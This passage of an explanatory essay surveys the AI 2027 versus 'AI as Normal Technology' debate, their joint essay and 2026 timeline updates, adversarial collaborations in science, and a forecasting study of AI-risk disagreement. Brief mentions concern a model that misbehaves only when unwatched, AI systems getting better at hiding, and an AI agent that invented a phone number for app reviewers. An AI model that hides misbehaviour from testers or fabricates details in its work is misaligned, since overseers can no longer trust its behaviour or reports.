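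The models that named the cruxes in advance were small, and for the 15 other events the model had not seen the web pages that the forecasts drew on. The study also counted every missed crux equally, regardless of how much it would have moved a forecast. Reber and colleagues mention a benchmark, CruxBench, that addresses this problem by measuring how far the answer to a model's chosen question moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for choosing the moment at random, where one bit is what you learn from a fair coin toss.

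Nobody has run the same test on people. If people resemble the models, the handbook's advice that each person begin by listing their own cruxes would be poor, because Tomas might sincerely name the off switch when his 1% depended on something else. Reading one finished forecast identified the cruxes better than asking in advance, and only comparing many forecasts found the full set. That agrees with Tyre's impression that shared cruxes usually turn up when people respond to each other's points. A facilitator, human or AI, might therefore do better to have Vera and Tomas each argue the whole case, and then look for where their arguments diverge.

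## What did two opposed groups of AI writers find when they compared their views?

In 2025, two groups of writers met to look for the point where their arguments about the future of AI diverged. Each group had already published its full case.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors include Eli Lifland, whose timeline model titotal criticised. In their scenario, progress speeds up sharply once AI systems take over AI research, and the story then splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown.

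Twelve days later, in April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society gradually. In their view, AI does good or harm when people use it, and organisations, professions and laws change slowly no matter how fast laboratories develop the technology.

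### Two misleading titles

Some readers took "normal" to mean dull. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered in September that they had not meant "nothing to see here, move along". They expect AI, like other powerful technologies, to have social effects that nobody foresees. They conceded that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but didn't think it would have conveyed that they were offering an alternative to the idea of superintelligence.

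Other readers agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor for the wrong reason. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, as if they had predicted that AI would stop improving. They had predicted that its effects would come slowly even if its abilities kept growing quickly. They said that neither a weak new model nor a sudden breakthrough would therefore be evidence for or against their view.

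The title "AI 2027" misled people too. In November 2025 its authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. The two can easily differ. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 50% chance that AGI will come after 2031.

### Is there a middle ground?

Many readers of both texts looked for a position between them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that these readers would find one, because each text rests on its own account of how technology changes society, and combining pieces of both risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They added that if their own view was wrong, it was probably wrong as a whole.

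That is a reason not to blend the two accounts, but a person can still be unsure which is right. Someone who gives each a 50% chance isn't contradicting themselves and has good reason to look for policies that would work in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow some mixing. They think a reader can consistently accept their arguments about the economy and reject their arguments about safety, or the reverse, because the two sets hardly overlap.

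Their doubts came partly from reading a long response to their essay by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called it a good-faith effort that mostly talked past them, and declined to answer it point by point. One of his cruxes was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They had barely mentioned it, because they think the main limits on AI's power are outside the AI system and can't be removed by improving its design. Recursive self-improvement was therefore much more of a crux for him than for them, rather as the off switch was a crux for Tomas but not for Vera.

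They also gave an example of how a single sentence can be misunderstood. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there was no particular reason for evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. But by human ability they meant what people can do with their tools, including AI, so a limit on unaided brains didn't count against the prediction. After reading his response several times, they still couldn't work out where they disagreed with him.

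They preferred moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. They said that people understand each other faster when they can answer immediately, and are more willing to ask stupid questions if someone will edit the conversation before it becomes public.

### The workshop and the joint essay

In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor attended, along with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. The participants tried to find questions about the near future on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they could not. The two sides disagreed greatly about the long run, but their predictions for the next few years overlapped a good deal.

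Carlini then drafted a statement of what they had in common, based on conversations there and at other meetings. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote it several times until it represented their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. The process was close to Raemon's suggestion that opponents talk in private and then publish something they have both approved.

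The procedure gives opponents more power than a pre-publication check does, because each side could refuse to sign. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that nobody's view is misstated, but a text that everyone must accept tends to contain many hedges such as "possible" and "probably".

The joint essay lists eleven agreements:

1. Until "strong AGI" exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be normal.
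3. AI will probably soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Developers should be open about safety, and outsiders should audit them.
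9. Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret, rapid jump in AI abilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Two months before the joint essay appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained that they deliberately didn't use the title "AI as *a* normal technology" because they weren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The first agreement nonetheless calls AI "a normal technology", and the second describes when it would stop being one.

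### What the shared definition settled

The authors defined strong AGI as AI systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. The authors call them "humans in the cloud" for short.

That definition let Narayanan and Kapoor accept the second agreement without conceding much. When a machine takes over one task, people usually move to another. A machine that learned new tasks better than any person would take over those too, so this pattern would break down. They said that if people developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, their view would have failed or ceased to be useful, which someone who had read only the title of their essay might not have expected.

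Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen made a similar concession, accepting that AI would behave like other technologies until the first strong AGI. They add in a footnote that they think this might stop being true somewhat earlier, especially if the last steps to strong AGI take a long time.

Without the words "normal" and "AGI", which Chalmers's method of elimination would remove, the two sides still disagree about whether a company could build machines that match the best people at all intellectual work without a long period of learning from use in the outside world. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think a company probably could, once AI does the research. Narayanan and Kapoor think building such machines would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace.

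They also disagree about what would happen once a company had a very capable system. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use medicine to explain their position. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly must think it would get round that delay. Kapoor and his co-authors want to ask how regulators could make trials faster, and they complain that both the enthusiasts and the people who point to the delay give that question too little attention.

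### Why the next few years may settle little

If both sides predict the same thing and it happens, neither has gained on the other. Suppose an observer is undecided between them. After an event E, the observer's odds on the normal-technology view (N) against the AI 2027 view (F) become

$$\frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid F)}$$

If both sides gave a benchmark result a 90% chance, the last fraction is 1 and the result doesn't help an observer tell which side is right. Because of the third agreement, then, benchmark scores can't serve as a simple test between the two views. The two sides also interpret the scores differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of whether AI can do a job. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is a gap between benchmark scores and job performance, but think some tests, such as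 those of research engineering, are very informative about how soon AI could automate AI research.

Both groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the AI 2027 group agreed "only barely", so asking for probabilities might have revealed a disagreement. Suppose the AI 2027 group gave a 60% chance that it would not arrive by then, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave 99%. If 2029 comes without strong AGI, an undecided observer should move from 50% to about 62% in favour of the normal-technology view. If it arrives sooner, the observer should move to about 98% in favour of the AI 2027 view. The near future could therefore still be informative, but mostly if strong AGI arrives before 2029.

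Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards, so even an early arrival might be hard to recognise. They also see their essay as partly a recommendation about how to treat AI, and events can't refute a recommendation the way they can refute a forecast. When the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, they declined to give a scenario because they thought doing so made sense only within the other side's worldview.

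### How the shared predictions have fared

The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that models had started to approach the maximum score on most major benchmarks. The prediction looks good so far, but it is a weak one because the authors only called the outcome possible.

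The authors also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. In Kapoor and colleagues' first experiment, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, at a cost of about $1,000. But it forgot where the correct credentials were and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and a person had to fix one of these errors. This is roughly the mix of skill and odd lapses that the joint essay described, though newer models may do better.

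Both groups also expected that in early 2029 AI would probably not be able to "independently discover new science". That prediction has already failed in mathematics, because AI systems have since solved some of the open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and aren't going to lose this ability by 2029. Computer proof checkers have confirmed some of the solutions.

Someone defending the prediction could answer that mathematics isn't science, or that Erdős had already posed the problems, so the machines didn't have to find questions worth asking. The first answer would only be a dispute over the word "science". There is some evidence for the second. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credit for each question.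 The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents drew conclusions from small, unsuitable datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and after unfavourable reviews they added caveats instead of changing the approach. They also left more than half of their model credit unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, had almost all the same faults.

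The study is small, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run it, are parties to the dispute. Still, it supports the prediction that AI will struggle to choose and carry out an open-ended study when no proof checker or score shows whether it has succeeded. This prediction is narrower than the one in the joint essay.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between the people who expected superintelligence soon and the people who didn't was weaker evidence than a reader of the joint essay might reasonably have thought. As Lohn's two experts showed, agreement adds little evidence when people have read the same material, and these authors had also spent months discussing it together. Opponents can miss the same thing, and here both groups expected AI to be slower to produce new results than it was, at least in mathematics.

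The agreement on timelines also depended on when the essay was written. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By the time of the joint essay, the three medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, which the authors attributed to events and to improvements in their timelines model. Kokotajlo could hardly have agreed in April 2025 that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. By late 2026, the AI 2027 side had largely stopped believing that claim.

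### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened their timelines in stages. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

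The change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good that a company would give up its human researchers before giving up the AI, even if the company could hire the best researchers in the world. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would be close to the joint essay's definition of strong AGI, so the agreement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 had lasted about a year.

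Their main evidence came from METR, which had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a score that combined many tests, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues inferred. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

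The estimate is uncertain, though. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, and says that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't account for the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the detailed evidence.

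Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate a date from the present speed-up. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing what to try. Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave February 2027. The similarity of these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data from the same company. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and said the modelling might contain errors.

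Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant* on the same day. They still held that AI's effects on society would be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves. They accepted that AI had advanced rapidly on tasks with checkable answers, but saw a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's score came mostly from tests with clear goals and checkable results, so Kapoor and Narayanan already discounted the kind of evidence that had most changed the forecasters' minds.

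They had, however, begun to give self-improving AI more attention. In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference that his framework was correct unless and until some discontinuity occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement. By November, he, Kapoor and Bommasani had announced a new non-profit, STABL, and measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement came first among its research plans. The emphasis had changed but perhaps not the belief, since he and Kapoor had already written in 2025 that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. The new emphasis still brings them closer to sharing Alexander's crux.

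The two sides agree on six points that bear on policy, but their main recommendations remain far apart. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and making all AI research public. After the November forecast, the group called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want societies to become better at withstanding the harm the models do.

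### The promised metrics

At the end of the joint essay, the two groups said they were working together on measurements that would show early on which of the two futures was coming. They do not appear to have published a jointly signed set of these measurements by December 2026.

The closest thing is CRUX, the project behind the App Store experiment and the study of AI research. Its name stands for "Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations", and the 17 researchers who launched it in April 2026 hold a range of views about AI's future. No *AI 2027* author was among them. The project gives AI agents long, messy tasks and examines in detail what they do, which avoids some weaknesses of benchmarks, but each experiment covers only one or a few tasks. Unless both sides agree in advance on what a result would mean, either can explain it away. Kokotajlo could call a failure a temporary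 flaw, and Narayanan could say that a success in the laboratory shows little about hospitals or courts.

A better test might use the period after AI takes over AI research, if it does. AI 2027 predicts very rapid change after that point, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world limits to slow it down. The joint essay describes this difference but gives no dates or quantities. Each side could predict now how much, for example, the time from a drug's discovery to its approval will fall in the three years after that point. Their answers should differ widely, and if AI takes over AI research in 2027, the result would be known by about 2030.

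### RAND's search for shared questions

The research institute RAND has tried to find common ground without settling whose forecast is right. According to RAND's *Framing the Challenge*, the institute's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI aims to move past disputes over definitions to practical implications. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (March 2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues tried to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies.

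They argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, and that each depends on the other. The first is a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their own affairs. The second is a set of international security arrangements that keeps relations between rivals stable enough for anyone to build the first. People can work on both without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly written in their guide that common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs.

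The approach may also apply to governments. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan (2026) introduces a Chinese translation of the RAND paper and highlights its claim that the United States and China, despite their rivalry, both want to avoid losing the ability to determine their own course.

Questions this broad can hide a disagreement, as the word "normal" did. Almost everybody wants people to keep meaningful control. Vera might think people have lost control once a company's AI designs the next AI and no employee can follow the work, while Tomas might think they still have it as long as a manager can cancel the project. Somebody would have to ask them both about the same case to discover that they disagree.

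## Has adversarial collaboration changed scientists' minds?

Scientists who disagree can often run an experiment, which Vera and Tomas can't do. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposed views agree in advance on how to test or investigate their disagreement, and then do the work together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method for more than twenty years, although his own first attempt had changed nobody's mind.

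That attempt was with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalls experiments on visual perception that the two had run about forty years earlier, when they disagreed about the role of attention. He would design a study, get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and run it. He got the results he expected, but within minutes she would explain why they fitted her theory after all. When she finally designed a test of his view and the results went against him, he also explained why they fitted his view.

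He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem to become cleverer once they have an unwelcome result to explain. Before an experiment, they reason forward from their theory. They would need an extra assumption to reconcile the theory with a result that seems to contradict it, and if the test is a serious one, that assumption is hard to find in advance, so they provisionally accept the test. Once they know the result, they can find the assumption much more easily by working backwards. They then sincerely believe that their only mistake was agreeing to the test.

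### The rules

Kahneman disliked the usual published exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which critics tend to caricature a position and then refute the weakest argument in the caricature. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman proposed a protocol to replace it, which they believed was new. Four months later, in *Erratum* (2001), they apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had used much the same method in 1988.

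Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock now run an Adversarial Collaboration Project that helps opposed scientists design joint research, as Penn Today's *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* describes. Their rules and the 2001 protocol together give roughly this procedure:

1. Agree on what each side claims. Clark and Tetlock want each side to describe the other's position in a way the other accepts as fair, which is close to Rapoport's first rule.
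2. Design a test that both sides consider fair. If they are far apart, an arbiter whom both trust settles disputes about the design and collects the data.
3. Commit to predictions. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least to some extent, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
4. Accept that the first study won't settle the matter, and let each side propose one more experiment after seeing the results.
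5. Publish together, whoever turns out to be right. If disagreements remain, each side writes its own discussion, to an agreed length. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other.

Writing down interpretations in advance makes the 15-point benefit harder to use unnoticed, and the extra experiments give people a legitimate way to use it. Many scientists now also preregister their work by publicly filing their predictions and planned analyses before they collect the data.

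Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) argue in *Keep your enemies close* that journals should build adversarial collaboration into peer review. They say that working with an opponent can stop scholars from choosing definitions that protect their favourite theory, which preregistration can't do.

### Linda the bank teller

The 2001 paper tested its protocol on the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky had argued that people make this mistake because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist.

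Ralph Hertwig suspected that part of the effect came from the wording. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does in a sentence about who came to a party. He proposed the clearer wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that the error would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked students how many of 100 women like Linda would fit a description. Different groups saw different descriptions. In the first experiment, each student also estimated the number in one unrelated category, high school teachers, and the error appeared, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig thought the extra category might be responsible and asked for an experiment without it. There the error disappeared, which supported his view. Kahneman then asked for an experiment with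 five extra categories, and the error returned.

| Description | One extra category | No extra category | Five extra categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "Bank tellers and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "Bank tellers and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Nobody had expected this pattern, and it led both men to ask a better question, which was how comparing several categories changes the way people think. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error. Kahneman conceded that people sometimes override judgements of resemblance. But Kahneman thought two of the three experiments had conclusively refuted the ambiguity explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule it out. According to the paper, its authors "did not agree when they began the collaboration, nor do they agree now".

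Later evidence favoured Kahneman on this point. A team that repeated the experiments in 2021 found the usual error with Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation, according to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. But the error did not appear with a second character, a bohemian called James.

### Money and happiness

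In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income but stops rising at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well past $200,000, by about the same amount each time income doubled. He had used phone prompts to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as facilitator (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*).

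They found both patterns. Among the least happy 15% or so, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. Among people in the middle, it rose steadily at all income levels, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

Each side had made a mistake that helped explain the conflict. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and people with high incomes scored 89% of the maximum on the positive ones. Such questions can identify miserable people but can't distinguish contented people from delighted ones, so the 2010 paper had in effect measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had looked only at averages and missed what was happening among the least happy people.

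This is the clearest case of mutual concession among the well-known collaborations. It was also an easy one, because both men agreed at the start that both studies were sound and that they needed an explanation that fitted both. Deaton took no part, and according to the paper, readers should not assume that he endorses it. The stakes were modest, because income has little to do with happiness in these data. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between households earning $15,000 and those earning $250,000.

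Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, then argued that the evidence for this reconciliation was thin. The collaborators had taken the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from Killingsworth's data. Their method also let happiness jump at the threshold, which makes little sense. Adversarial collaborators will catch assumptions that favour the other side, but they may overlook one that suits them both.

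### Two theories of consciousness

The largest of these projects compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when regions at the front of the brain broadcast it to the rest. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back. Planning began in 2018, according to Zimmer (2025) in *The New York Times*.

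In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity in three ways, including through electrodes implanted in 34 epilepsy patients. Proponents of the two theories helped choose the predictions and agreed in advance what would count as a failure, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

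Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes there showed that pattern. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back would last as long as the picture did, and it did at 25 of 657 electrodes. But the theory also predicted that regions at the back would stay synchronised the whole time, and they did not.

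Both theories had therefore failed a test that their own supporters had accepted. The paper presents the neutral researchers' account of the problems for each theory and the two camps' own interpretations, but it gives no verdict. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace supporters have since published their own reading of the data.

Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. Oscar Ferrante, the paper's first author, told a podcast from The Transmitter (2025) that people hardly ever change their minds, even in an adversarial collaboration, and that changing minds had not been the project's aim. He hoped that doctoral students would take up the questions the project raised.

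One participant, Christof Koch, conceded a bet in 2023. Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, had bet David Chalmers in 1998 that scientists would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. According to Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness*, the project's results supported his concession. But the bet was about the field's progress, so Koch could lose it without giving up his theory.

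The project did little to reduce disagreement in the wider field. After the team announced its first results in 2023, many experts signed an open letter arguing that integrated information theory was not scientific, according to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*. Other critics doubt that adversarial collaboration can work in consciousness research. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that there are more than two dozen theories, while each project takes years and tests only a few. Theorists can also revise a theory that fails a test. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that either camp could change its claims about brain regions and keep its theory's mathematical or computational core.

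### Are conservatives more rigid?

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, both are equally rigid, or people at the extremes are the most rigid. They first had to agree on what "rigid" meant. They listed 44 ways researchers had measured it and dropped every one that any of them objected to. The only one left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

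In two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political claims, read evidence for them and rated them again. In the second study, which used a scale from 0 to 100, liberals moved an average of 14.7 points towards the evidence and conservatives 12.8. Across both studies, participants who were one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less, and those who were one standard deviation more extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

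The team agreed on these numbers but not on what they meant. Someone who thought conservatives were more rigid could point out that the difference went the expected way in both studies, while someone who thought the sides were alike could reply that a difference of a point or two hardly counts. Both camps could claim some support because the collaborators had deliberately not agreed in advance how large a difference would matter. Any cut-off seemed arbitrary, and they wanted to weigh the results together. The closest they came to a concession was a shared remark that researchers, themselves included, may need to update their beliefs and stop asking who is more rigid.

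An opponent's veto removes biased measures, but it may also leave only a small part of the original dispute to test. A psychologist who cares about dogmatism in general could accept every result in the paper and still say that it tested something else.

### An AI model as organiser

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models for the early steps of adversarial collaboration. Two camps disagreed about why people overestimate how many faces in a display belong to an ethnic minority. The models extracted each camp's claims from the debate, organised them and suggested experiments, which the researchers then refined. In two preregistered experiments, participants overestimated the minority's share of the faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority where the participants lived.

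When the camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged. Because the participants stated their confidence, this is better evidence that disputants changed their minds than anything in the Linda or ideology papers. The AI may not have contributed to the change, since, as Mellers and colleagues acknowledge, no other group went through the same process without AI. The models did make the method easier to start, and participants may accept a summary of their views more readily from a machine than from a rival.

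### How often do the participants change their minds?

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) provides the only systematic count. The researchers contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects answered. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated". Nobody said the results had supported the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had moved too little. The researchers knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

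Even the 34% needs careful interpretation. The question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so a person could answer yes when only the opponent had moved. The answers are also recollections, sometimes of work done decades earlier. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the answers exclude pairs who fell out halfway, and those pairs probably changed their minds less.

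The rest weren't necessarily stubborn, however. An arbiter of several collaborations told the researchers that nobody had entirely changed their mind, but that no results so far had warranted it, because both sides usually turned out to have exaggerated. A reasonable update can also be hard to see from outside. Suppose a psychologist is 90% sure of her theory, and the agreed experiment gives a result that is four times as likely if her rival is right. Her odds should fall from 9:1 to 9:4, which is a probability of 69%. That is a large change, but she will still defend her theory.

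Late in life, Kahneman gave a harsher verdict. He said in his lecture that, as a first approximation, "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters", and he included himself. He had publicly retracted a chapter of his best-known book after other scientists failed to reproduce many of the studies in it, but he couldn't think of any important opinion he had changed as a result.

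Kahneman still thought adversarial collaboration was worthwhile even if nobody conceded. He had always ended up on friendlier terms with his opponents. He and Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted, spent six or seven years agreeing on three conditions for trusting it. They became close friends, though neither changed his basic attitude. Kahneman also thought that everyone except the theorist eventually notices when a theory survives only through excuses, so a collaboration can persuade the audience even if the disputants don't change their minds. Participants seem to value the work too, since 27 of the 29 in the survey would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions.

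### Amateurs

In 2018 and 2019 Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, ran contests for adversarial collaborations on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Pairs of readers who disagreed about a question reviewed the existing evidence and wrote a joint summary. He published four entries in 2018, on subjects such as compulsory vaccination and the treatment of transgender children, and eight in 2019, on subjects such as meat-eating, circumcision and abortion.

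These entries show that people with no professional stake can complete the procedure, at least without experiments. They are much weaker evidence of how often it works, because some teams dropped out before submitting and readers see only the pairs who agreed on a text. Volunteers for such a contest are also likely to be unusually open to persuasion. Two of the 2019 entries were about whether automation will cause an economic crisis and whether humanity should colonise space to reduce the risk of extinction. On questions like these, a pair can agree on a summary of the literature and still have no way to find out who is right.

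### What would a test of AI risk look like?

The same problem is worse for AI risk. Mellers could ask another hundred students about Linda whenever Hertwig or Kahneman wanted a new experiment, but nobody can build a superintelligent machine a hundred times and count how often people survive. After a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to write a joint paper, and if none has happened by 2040, Vera can say that the danger is still ahead.

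The two sides can run experiments on related questions, such as whether testers can catch a model that misbehaves only when nobody is watching. But such experiments bear only weakly on the main dispute. In the invented double crux, a result like that changed Tomas's estimate by less than a percentage point. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes a similar difficulty in a young science. To find an experiment about which every theory makes a prediction, collaborators may settle for one that is peripheral to the theories, and some collaborators can make a prediction only by adding assumptions they have little confidence in. If Tomas lost such a test, he could easily explain the result away by saying that future systems will be built differently, and Vera could do the same by saying that they will be better at hiding.

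Speed is another problem, since the consciousness project took about seven years from the first plans to publication. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, a study that took that long would report on systems that nobody uses any more. Neutral laboratories would also be hard to find, because many of the people who can run large experiments on the most advanced models work for the companies that sell them.

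Vera and Tomas can still follow part of the procedure despite these difficulties. They can agree on what each of them claims, define the catastrophe they are arguing about, and write down what they would think if particular things happened over the next few years. Researchers who brought AI sceptics and worried experts together for eight weeks in 2023 had to rely on forecasts and arguments of this kind.

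## What happened when AI sceptics and worried experts argued for eight weeks?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, paid 22 people to argue about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half thought it quite possible and half thought it very unlikely. The organisers, who included Philip Tetlock, wanted to know why thoughtful people disagree so much, and whether more time and better conversations would bring them together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported in March 2024 that neither group had moved far towards the other. Lohn's 250-fold gap comes from this study. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

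The 11 sceptics had taken part in a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022. Each had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with good explanations and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on resolved questions, and two were domain experts. To find the 11 concerned participants, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. It expected each concerned participant to put the chance of extinction above 10%.

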